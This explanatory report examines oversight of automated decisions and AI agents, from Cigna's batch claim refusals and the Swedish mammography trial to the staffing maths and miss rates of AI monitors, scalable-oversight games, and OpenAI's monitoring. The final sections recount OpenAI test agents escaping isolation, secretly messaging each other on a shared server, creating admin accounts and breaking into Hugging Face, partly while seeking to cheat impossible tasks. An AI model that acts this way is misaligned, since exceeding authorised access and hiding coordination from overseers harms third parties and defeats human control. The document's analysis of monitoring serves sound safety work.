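The age of a backup largely determines how much work a deletion creates. Suppose a company records 200 bookings a day and needs five minutes to reconstruct each one by hand. If its newest backup is 90 days old, it must reconstruct 18,000 bookings, which takes 1,500 hours. With a backup from the previous night, it must reconstruct at most 200, which takes less than 17 hours. In both cases the agent made the same mistake, and a supervisor would have had to refuse the same command to prevent it.

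Developers and researchers publish little about how to recover from an agent's mistakes. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers. Forty clearly described how agents use tools, and 37 described how to record what agents do. Only six made clear where an agent stops for a check, and only two explained recovery. The sample was not random, and companies may have private recovery procedures.

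A record of an agent's actions can help an engineer find out what the agent deleted, but restoring the data requires a copy that the agent could not reach. A deployer can test recovery before an accident by restoring a backup to a separate system and timing it. The test takes some of an engineer's time, and the deployer has to repeat it as the company's systems change.

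## Doctors' sign-off, triage and local monitoring in health care

Health insurers had doctors sign off on software's decisions long before programmers began approving the actions of coding agents, and the quality of the doctors' approvals is just as doubtful. Health care has also tried other arrangements. A screening programme can let software decide whether one or two radiologists read each X-ray. A hospital can periodically test whether a model is still accurate for its own patients, without reviewing individual cases.

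### How Cigna's doctors refused 300,000 claims

American health insurers can refuse to pay for treatment they consider medically unnecessary. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, were signing these refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents.

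Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna considers the test necessary. If it is, Cigna pays; otherwise the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by the company, for a signature. Former employees said the directors saw no patient records, and one former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 refusals.

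Doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on each refusal can sign off 300,000 in 100 hours, less than a third of what one full-time doctor works in two months. At five minutes each, the same refusals would take 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full-time for two months. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each refusal by hand would be inefficient and require hiring many more medical directors.

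The quick signature also led Cigna to refuse more claims. A conventional refusal passes through a nurse and a medical director and can cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna used to pay many cheap claims without reviewing them. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. A company presentation estimated that this would produce 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal, so conventional review would probably have cost more than it saved. Cigna added the test, which gave doctors thousands more decisions to sign and almost no time for each.

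None of this shows how many refusals were wrong. Appeals reveal some errors, but Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. ProPublica later reported that a member of Congress had written to Cigna, citing a reversal rate of about 80% for some refusals. Those refusals were of requests made before treatment, so the rate is weak evidence about PxDx.

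In a public reply, Cigna said that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and refuses less than 1% of all the company's claims. If the 94% held in the two months ProPublica examined, the software checked about 5 million claims and paid 4.7 million of them without a doctor. Cigna added that the review happens after treatment, that doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code, and that patients of in-network doctors should not receive a bill. It also said that the savings go to its clients and that its directors have no incentive to refuse claims. ProPublica found that the directors received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled.

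Cigna also objected to the word "algorithm" and said that the software only matches codes. The correction is fair if readers imagine a machine-learning model assessing each patient. But it makes little difference to the doctor's role, because a doctor can approve results from a simple list as carelessly as results from an advanced model.

### The lawsuit over who made the decision

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) let part of the case continue. Cigna's insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that it kept the promise because directors used the software and signed the refusals. The judge found that the plans could not reasonably mean that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director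 pushes the button". He added that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

At that stage a court assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish how Cigna's doctors worked. Three of the six plaintiffs could not pursue the claims about PxDx because they did not rebut Cigna's evidence that the system had never reviewed their bills. The court also dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits; a plan can allow a refusal even when the insurer followed an improper procedure.

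In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gave no other figure. It said that directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information" before they approved a refusal.

By August 2026 only two named plaintiffs remained, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the two sides proposed 29 October as the deadline for the plaintiffs to ask the court to treat the case as a class action. The court had set the trial for November 2027, more than five years after the doctors signed the reviews.

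### What California and Medicare require of a reviewer

The California Legislature has since passed a more specific rule, *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), which bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may decide what is necessary, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's relevant medical history and individual circumstances. The law has applied since January 2025, according to Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*.

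The law covers reviews both before and after treatment. It applies to "an artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer cannot avoid it by arguing that its system is too simple to count as AI. A reviewer who sees only billing codes would not meet the standard. But the law sets no minimum time per case and no limit on how many cases a doctor may decide in a day, so an inspector would have to work out from the insurer's records whether the doctor considered the patient's history.

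California also requires an insurer to give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for a refusal. This gives the signature some practical value, because the doctor can dispute the refusal with the person responsible. The rule also limits how many refusals one person can reasonably sign. One Cigna director refused about 60,000 claims in a month. If 1% of those refusals had each led to a ten-minute call, the director would have spent 100 hours on the telephone that month.

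Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older Americans, began a six-year experiment in January 2026 called WISeR, short for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction. According to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, technology companies review requests in six states for a small set of treatments that the agency considers prone to fraud or overuse, such as skin substitutes and certain knee operations. The companies usually have to answer within 72 hours. Software can approve a request, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal.

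Under this rule, clinicians' workload depends on the number of refusals. If a company receives 10,000 requests, refuses 2,000 and spends 15 minutes on each refusal, its clinicians work 500 hours. If it refuses 500, they work 125 hours. Approvals need no clinician, which seems reasonable when the main fear is that patients will go without care. Auditors must then catch software that approves operations patients don't need.

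CMS pays the companies a share of the savings from refusals, which gives them a reason to refuse too often. The agency's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several safeguards. A company loses its payment if a successful appeal overturns the refusal. It is paid only once per patient for a given service and must process unlimited resubmissions at its own expense. CMS also audits decisions regularly and can cut payments or expel a company whose decisions are inaccurate. The American College of Physicians still warned of unintended consequences in September 2025, according to its article *CMS Introduces Prior Authorization Model That Incorporates Artificial Intelligence in the Process* (2025).

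Audits matter more than appeals if few people appeal. Imagine that 100 of a company's 1,000 refusals are wrong. If patients and doctors appeal 5% of the wrong refusals, the rate that Cigna expected, the company loses its payment for about five of them and keeps it for the other 95. An auditor who rechecks 200 of the 1,000 refusals at random should find about 20 wrong ones and can estimate the error rate for all 1,000. Appeals may be more common under WISeR, because the treatments are expensive and a doctor can ask for a discussion with another clinician when resubmitting a request.

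### The Swedish mammography trial

Radiologists have much better evidence about using AI for triage in breast screening. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram, and such specialists are scarce. According to Lund University, whose researchers led the MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial, AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for them.

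The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in equal numbers to AI-supported screening or standard double reading (HealthDay, 2026). Earlier analyses of the trial found that AI support cut radiologists' reading work by 44% and raised the number of cancers detected by 29% (ICT&health, *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*, 2026).

Standard screening of 100 women takes 200 readings. The 44% cut leaves 112, so if every mammogram had at least one reader, about 12 of the 100 had two. Two radiologists still looked at the images that the software rated most worrying, and every result was checked by at least one radiologist. Cigna's software also sorted cases into easy and difficult ones, but doctors then spent about a second on each difficult case.

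Single reading might have missed tumours that a second radiologist would have seen, so detecting more cancers with less work would not have been enough to show that the method was safe. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore counted interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last scheduled one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading.

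In groups of about 53,000 women, those rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 cancers. The gap of 11 cases could easily have arisen by chance, though some reports, including one by ecancer, present it as a 12% reduction. A rough calculation from the counts gives a 95% range from about 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial's formal conclusion was that AI-supported screening was non-inferior, meaning it was not worse by more than a margin set in advance. This is stronger support for using AI to save radiologists' time than for the claim that it prevents missed cancers.

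Screening found the extra cancers without raising the rate of false alarms. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, according to the medical reference service epocrates, so about 15 of every 1,000 women without cancer in each group had a false alarm. It is harder to say how much the extra detections helped, because some of those tumours might have grown too slowly ever to cause symptoms, and two years is too short to find out.

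Several features of screening made such a clear answer possible. A missed tumour usually causes symptoms eventually, and a doctor outside the trial diagnoses it, so mistakes are discovered without anyone appealing. The control group showed how many cancers ordinary double reading missed. The readers were specialists who could judge an image for themselves. Because the trial compared whole arrangements, its results include the effects of any automation bias among radiologists who looked at the software's marks.

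This certainty required a trial with more than 100,000 women and two years of follow-up. MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported screening to have reported results, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. Jessie Gommers, the trial's lead author, and colleagues state that Swedish cancer organisations and the government funded it, so the evidence does not depend on a company's own measurements, unlike most figures on AI agents. In a statement reprinted by AJMC, Gommers said that AI could free radiologists for other clinical work. The trial cannot show whether radiologists who read with AI for a decade will still be as good at finding what the software misses.

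### When a doctor's review can change the decision

A radiologist who reads a mammogram has the same image as the software and can see a tumour that it scored as harmless. By Cigna's own account, a director reviewing a claim had the codes, the policy and some basic information. The software had already found that the codes did not match, and studying them for longer would not have changed that. Only something outside the codes, such as a symptom in the patient's notes, could have justified a different answer. A minimum review time per claim would therefore have achieved little without access to the notes.

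Access to the notes is not enough either if disagreeing takes much more effort than agreeing. A director who can refuse 50 claims with one click but has to open a file to approve one will probably open few files. Most of the testers in Anthropic's coding study approved the dangerous command, even though it was on the screen and they needed no other information.

As with coding agents, a high approval rate alone is weak evidence that reviewers aren't reading. A regulator could test reviewers with planted errors, by taking 100 claims that patient records plainly justify paying and mixing them in with the ordinary refusals. Reviewers who reject all 100 are signing without checking, however accurate the software is on other claims. CMS's audits of WISeR decisions could provide a similar test if auditors compared the software's proposal with the clinician's final decision and the patient's record.

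### Checking a model after installation

A trial or audit measures a model's accuracy at particular sites during a particular period. Afterwards the accuracy can drift, meaning that it changes because of changes in the patients, the equipment or the way doctors work, even though the model is the same. For example, a new mammography machine might produce slightly different images, and the software might give them lower risk scores. Fewer women would then get a second reading, although nobody had chosen to reduce the number.

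A model's alarms can become less reliable just because the patients change. Suppose a model warns nurses about 80% of the patients who will deteriorate and 10% of those who won't. On a ward where 100 of 1,000 patients deteriorate, it raises 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones. If the hospital extends it to wards where only 20 in 1,000 deteriorate, it raises 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones. The share of correct alarms falls from 47% to 14%, and nurses may reasonably begin to ignore the alarms.

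Simple rules also go out of date. Cigna says more than 200 diagnosis codes justify a vitamin D test. If new research showed that another diagnosis justified the test, software with the old list would keep rejecting valid claims until someone updated it.

No single employee is well placed to notice drift. A nurse sees false alarms but not the alarms that should have sounded. The IT department can see that the model is running, but not whether its answers are right. The provider may see results from many hospitals without knowing that one of them has a new machine or has changed its record-keeping. Someone has to connect the model's predictions with what later happened to the patients, and this is usually the laborious part. Successful warnings make it harder, because if a nurse treats a patient in time, the patient does not deteriorate and the correct alarm looks false in the records.

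A hospital can't run a test like MASAI's for rare outcomes. A clinic that screens 10,000 women should see about 18 interval cancers at the trial's standard rate. If drift raised that rate by a fifth, the clinic would expect about 21, but chance alone moves the count by about four either way. The clinic would do better to watch figures that change quickly, such as the average risk score, the share of women sent for double reading and the share called back. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to investigate, though it doesn't prove that the model has become less accurate.

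When the outcome is more common, an auditor can test the model directly. To measure a detection rate of around 80% to within five percentage points, the auditor needs about 250 patients who had the condition. If 2% of patients have it, finding that many requires 12,500 records, which a small hospital might take years to accumulate. Reading 250 files at ten minutes each takes about 42 hours. If extracting the data, analysing it and discussing the results with the ward take another 58 hours, one check of one model takes about 100 hours.

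The next table applies this to a hospital with 100 models, counting 2,000 working hours a year per employee. The hours per check are assumptions, chosen to show how quickly the required staffing changes.

| Hours to check one model | Staff needed for yearly checks | Staff needed for quarterly checks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 4 |
| 100 | 5 | 20 |
| 300 | 15 | 60 |

This work increases with the number of different models and the frequency of checks, but hardly at all with the number of patients, so it burdens small hospitals most. They could share the work by pooling their data or relying on the provider's tests, but they might then miss faults that occur only at one site. A hospital could also check its riskiest models every quarter and the rest once a year. With 100 hours per check and ten models in the risky group, it would need 6.5 employees instead of 20.

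California's SB 1120 already requires health insurers to review the performance, use and outcomes of their software "periodically", revise it to maximise accuracy, and keep it open to inspection by the state. The law does not specify how often they must review it or how many cases they must examine. An insurer could comply by checking a small sample of its refusals each year or by employing several people to check them continuously, and the continuous check would reveal errors much sooner.

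## AI systems that check other AI systems

In the Swedish mammography trial, software scored every image, and the score determined how many radiologists looked at it. Companies that run large numbers of AI agents use a similar arrangement. An automated reviewer, usually another AI model, reads each action or finished session and scores how likely it is to be a problem. Scores above a chosen threshold raise alerts, which people examine. Lowering the threshold catches more real problems but also produces more false alarms.

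### How many alerts reach people

The number of alerts is:

alerts = cases × [true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate]

The true rate is the share of cases that have a real problem. The detection rate is the share of those cases that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags.

Suppose a provider's agents run 10 million sessions a day and 100 of them, or one in 100,000, have a real problem. If an AI reviewer flags almost all of those 100 but also flags 0.1% of the harmless sessions, it raises about 10,000 false alarms, and only about 1% of its alerts are real. If people spend five minutes checking each alert, 10,000 alerts take 833 hours, a day's work for 104 full-time employees. Covering weekends as well would take about 146 employees.

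The table shows how the workload changes with volume and with the false-alarm rate, in rounded figures.

| Sessions a day | False-alarm rate | Alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Reviewers needed each day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.1% | 10,000 | 1% | 104 |
| 100 million | 0.1% | 100,000 | 1% | 1,040 |
| 10 million | 1% | 100,000 | 0.1% | 1,040 |
| 10 million | 0.01% | 1,100 | 9% | 11 |
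| 100 million | 0.01% | 11,000 | 9% | 115 |

A provider whose traffic grows tenfold therefore has to cut its false-alarm rate to about a tenth of its current level to keep the same number of reviewers. The detection rate hardly affects staffing. If the reviewer in the first row caught only half of the real problems, it would raise 50 fewer alerts out of about 10,000, too small a change for anyone to notice from the workload.

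A reviewer who clears 12 alerts an hour would see about one real problem in an eight-hour shift, and would probably develop the approval fatigue seen among users of coding agents. Alerts can also surge well above the average. If a faulty update caused a real problem in 1% of sessions, it would create 100,000 genuine alerts in a day, or ten days' work for the 104 reviewers. Reid and colleagues include oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways systems of many agents can fail.

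### Published error rates

Anthropic has published error rates for the automated check that replaced most permission prompts in Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, fixed rules first let through routine actions such as reading a file. A fast filter then screens the remaining actions and errs on the side of blocking. A slower stage reasons about any action the filter flags and decides whether to block it.

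In a test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's own staff, the fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second stage reduced that to 0.4%. But of Anthropic's 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to go beyond what its user had authorised, the filter alone missed 6.6%, and the two stages together missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

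People see very few of these alerts. When the check blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and tries a safer approach. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to produce 20 mistaken blocks, so false alarms should rarely interrupt anyone unless the check keeps blocking the same harmless step.

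Error rates from one kind of work may not apply to another. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a separate test of 128 scenarios based on four routine jobs, such as restarting a service. The requests varied in how specific they were and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 dangerous actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones (20%). By BestHub's figures, 51 of the missed actions never reached the AI check because the fixed rules let them through. Another Claude model labelled the actions, with some human verification, and the scenarios were not a sample of ordinary use. The 81% is therefore a poor estimate of everyday performance, but it shows how much a published error rate can change with the workload.

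Other AI auditors also produce many false alarms. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports on a study in which AI models caught about 98% of reward hacking, where an agent earns a good score without doing the task as intended. The models also raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so 40% of their alerts were real. That share is far better than the 1% in the example above, but as with hospital alarms, it would fall if reward hacking were rarer.

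### Who follows up at OpenAI and Anthropic

In October 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors its models. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, lightweight probes first look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. An AI reviewer then reads the reasoning and tool use in the cases they flag, and an investigating agent reconstructs what happened in the most worrying ones. OpenAI skips the probes and has the AI reviewer check everything in its most advanced training runs and in its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent.

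OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that passes the probes to the next layer, as a sampling audit of the probes. If the AI reviewer finds five real problems in that sample, the probes have probably missed about 100. This estimate excludes problems that the AI reviewer also misses.

People can follow up on alerts quickly. In September a model in training reached the live internet, and OpenAI's monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI also ran its new monitors on the records of July's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The monitors raised an alert at a point in the records more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. This replay is weaker evidence,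 because OpenAI had expanded the monitoring after the break-in and knew what had happened.

Follow-up is much more limited outside frontier training. OpenAI's alerts there reach people only during working hours and are switched off for internal Codex traffic, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). An alert raised at 6 p.m. on a Friday could wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI should have monitored between May and July may have gone unreviewed. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the faults they found.

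Diario TI also reports that Anthropic reviews only a 0.2% sample of some of its internal traffic. That traffic included incidents in which Anthropic's models accessed real systems during cybersecurity tests. At that rate, a problem that appears in only one transcript has a one in 500 chance of being reviewed.

### When two checkers miss the same problems

A second AI checker helps only if it catches problems that the first one misses. If each checker misses 10% of problems and either can raise an alert, together they miss 1% when their misses are independent, but they may still miss 10% when they have the same weaknesses.

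A second checker loses much of its benefit if it shares some of the first one's blind spots. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of problems, and half of those misses are problems that neither can recognise. Together they miss about 5.3%, more than five times the 1% that independent checkers would miss. Adding more checkers with the same blind spot would not bring the figure below 5%. Two copies of one model are an extreme case, but different models trained on similar data may well share some weaknesses too.

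Anthropic's experiment with paid testers measures this overlap, although it compares an AI checker with people. The automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the check had caught, but only 5% of those it had missed. If the testers' misses had been independent of the check's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116, but they stopped six. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance. The most likely explanation is that some commands were hard for both the testers and the check to recognize as dangerous.

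A checker's mistakes may be more independent of the agent's if the two have different information. Claude Code's check receives the user's messages and the proposed action, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Anthropic found that the check did worse on a set of unauthorised actions when it received those as well, and suspects that the agent's framing influenced the verdict.

The effect of a second checker also depends on how the deployer combines the two. Suppose two independent checkers each catch 90% of problems and raise false alarms on 0.1% of harmless sessions. In the example with 10 million sessions, alerting when either one flags a session would catch 99 of the 100 problems but produce 20,000 false alarms. Requiring both to flag it would catch only 81 problems but produce just ten false alarms. Claude Code's second stage works in this stricter way, which is why it reduced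 false alarms and increased misses.

### Ray's model of a supervised team

The cost of AI checking also affects how many agents a deployer will want to run. *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) analyses this using the economics of incentives. In the model, a designer chooses the number of agents and how strongly to reward them. The designer cannot see what each agent contributes, only a measure of the team's output that contains random error.

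The variance of that error is G(n)σ², where σ² is the general uncertainty of measurement and G grows faster than n, so each additional agent increases this variance more than the last one did. Ray also assumes that agents avoid variable rewards, for instance because a very low payment could exhaust an agent's computing budget. Rewarding agents for results therefore costs more when the measure is noisier.

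An AI supervisor can reduce the noise. If it puts m units of resources into monitoring, at a cost of k each, the variance falls to G(n)σ²/m. When G(n) = An^γ, with γ greater than 1, the best team size is:

n = [q ÷ (2γcσ√(Ark))]^(2/(γ − 1))

where q is the price of a unit of output, c reflects the agents' cost of effort and r their aversion to risk. If γ is 2, halving the supervisor's cost doubles the best team size. Doubling σ cuts the team to a quarter.

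Ray's main result is that the designer should respond to changed conditions by adjusting the number of agents, not their rewards. At the best team size, the reward per unit of measured output is q(γ − 1)/γ, which doesn't depend on uncertainty, risk aversion or either cost. A supervisor is worth having only if it makes a much larger team possible. When γ is 2, the best team with a supervisor must be more than twice as large as the best team without one.

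His formulas also imply that cheaper monitoring does not reduce the monitoring budget. With γ at 2, halving the unit cost k doubles the number of agents and quadruples the amount of monitoring, so total monitoring spending doubles and spending per agent stays the same. If deployers behave this way, cheap AI supervisors will lead them to run more agents and buy more supervision.

The model is purely theoretical. Ray assumes identical agents with similar tasks and leaves out ethical and safety constraints. He also treats all measurement error as random, so more monitoring always makes the measure more accurate. A supervisor's blind spot would cause consistent errors, which more monitoring by the same supervisor would not remove. In the model, the supervisor is an AI system and nobody checks its work, so the model can't be used to predict how many people a deployer would need.

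### When the overseen system outgrows its overseer

Anthropic's internal monitors are weaker models than the agents they watch, according to Diario TI. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how much such a gap matters. They had language models play four games in which an overseer, the "Guard", tries to catch or stop an opponent called the "Houdini". From the results they gave each model separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini, using the Elo system from chess:

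chance that the Guard wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400))

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9% of the time. The researchers measured general ability using Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They estimated how skill in each role rises with general ability, then calculated the Guard's chances against a Houdini whose general ability is 400 points higher.

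| Game | Guard's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap | Role that gains more from ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | Guard |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer in a party game | 13.5% | Guard |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% | Houdini |
| Wargames | Keep an AI contained in a role-played scenario | 9.4% | Guard |

A judge who guessed would be right half the time, so the debate figure is less impressive than it looks. In all four games, the Guard's chances generally fell as the gap widened. The code results were a little more encouraging than they appear in the table, because although more capable models produced more hidden faults that worked, those faults were no harder to detect.

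The estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every check has to succeed, so the chances multiply, and in the example below chaining helps only when the game favours the Guard. Suppose each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. If neither role has an advantage at equal ability, a Guard overseeing a model 400 points stronger succeeds 9% of the time. Splitting the gap into two steps of 200 points gives a 24% chance at each step and only 6% overall. If the game instead favours the Guard by 400 points, one step succeeds 50% of the time, and two steps succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% overall.

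These percentages don't measure how often deployed monitors fail. Engels and colleagues used simplified games and instructed the Houdinis to deceive, whereas an ordinary coding agent seldom tries to beat its checker. The models they tested are also well out of date, but the gap in capability between the two models matters more than the age of either. The finding is therefore still a reason to upgrade a checker whenever the agents it checks improve.

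### Where the human limit goes

AI can check far more text than people can, which is one argument that automated checking removes the human limit on oversight. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR used AI to read about 1,300 agent transcripts after the Hugging Face break-in, at a cost of roughly $400,000. That is about $300 per transcript, and many ran to millions of tokens. At the reading speed used in Anthropic's employment study, a person would need 50 hours to read one million tokens, which would cost $2,500 at $50 an hour. Near the end, METR was allowed up to 400 million tokens a minute, as much as 1.2 million people could read in that time.

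Automated checks may also be more accurate than the people they replace, as they were in Anthropic's experiment with the testers. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

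The opposing view is that the limit becomes the number of people who set the thresholds and check the AI checkers. Suppose a provider has 10 million sessions a day and 20 reviewers, who can handle 1,920 alerts a day. It has to raise the alert threshold until the false-alarm rate is below 0.02%. The shortage of reviewers therefore causes the system to miss more real problems, which are much harder to notice than a backlog of alerts.

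Someone also has to decide what the checker should allow. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. A user who asks Claude to "clean up" some work may or may not want anything deleted. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express (*When AI agents slip the leash*) that a monitoring system "can only be as good as the boundary it checks against", and that many organisations never write that boundary down.

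Measuring what a checker misses also takes people. If the reviewer in the first example caught 90 of the 100 daily problems, the other ten would be among the almost 10 million sessions it had passed. An auditor who checked those sessions at random would probably need decades to find one. Planting known problems takes far less work, since a checker that catches all of 300 planted cases probably misses fewer than 1% of problems of that kind. But people have to keep inventing new cases. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking Claude Code's check, and the improvements that followed cut the check's miss rate on such attacks from 12% to 7%. An AI system may also evade its monitor, and the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

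The evidence supports the first view for reading and the second for judgement. Setting rules and testing checkers takes more work when a deployer adds checkers, changes its rules or updates its models, but hardly any more when the same agents run ten times as many sessions. Total human work could therefore grow much more slowly than the number of agents, if false-alarm rates fall about as fast as volume rises. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

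## Who noticed and who responded when agents reached outside systems in 2026

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI was not yet running the monitors that later flagged the attack in a replay. It relied on conventional security tools and on-call staff, who did receive warnings. In June, another of its agents entered an Australian government website, and nobody at OpenAI noticed for almost eight weeks. OpenAI was training or testing the agents in both cases, so only its own staff could supervise them.

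### The warnings before the break-in

The July agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn known software faults into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. But the agents shared an internal server that supplied software packages. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that agents in earlier training runs began leaving each other messages on that server in May. An internal team saw some of these messages, and some forbidden internet access, around the end of that month.

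On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights on the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and to the agents' improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop, and it continued for another week until the agents' traffic crashed the server late on 4 July. Responders then found an unauthorised administrator account, took the server offline and reported the fault to JFrog, which makes the software. Testing resumed on 7 July with a new server, and within a day agents were sending each other messages again.

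The first alert came within about a day, and the delay came from how people handled it. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board in early July, or did not grasp its significance, although responders had found it on 27 June. Extra staff would not have helped unless someone had passed that information on. The on-call staff may also have had an innocent explanation for the activity, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things.

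Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

### Two companies investigate one attack

The agents got into Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July and stayed until Monday. In its *Security incident disclosure*, Hugging Face (2026) credits AI-assisted monitoring with connecting the signals that exposed the attack. But according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT services firm noze, Hugging Face later reported that its systems did not combine the signals from several security tools or raise their priority during the attack. Staff cut off the agents' access on 13 July, about two and a half days after the first confirmed leak of internal data.

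On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data had been affected.

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials and that its records contained the name of an OpenAI server. The companies identified the attacker only after comparing the evidence each held.

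In a statement the following day, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally" and that Hugging Face had already begun containment. The claim of internal discovery is accurate for OpenAI's own systems, but the alert came six days after Hugging Face had stopped the attack. If the agents had done nothing after 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of their role only from Hugging Face.

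Containing the agents also took time. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and nearly five hours later an agent could still create an administrator account. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 such accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything running on that family of models, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version.

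The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on a weekend, as did most of the attack. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, though such cover is expensive for a small team.

### Reconstructing what 1,200 agents did

On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). According to that analysis, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

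These agents' failures were correlated because many agents had an impossible task and began looking for a way to cheat. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

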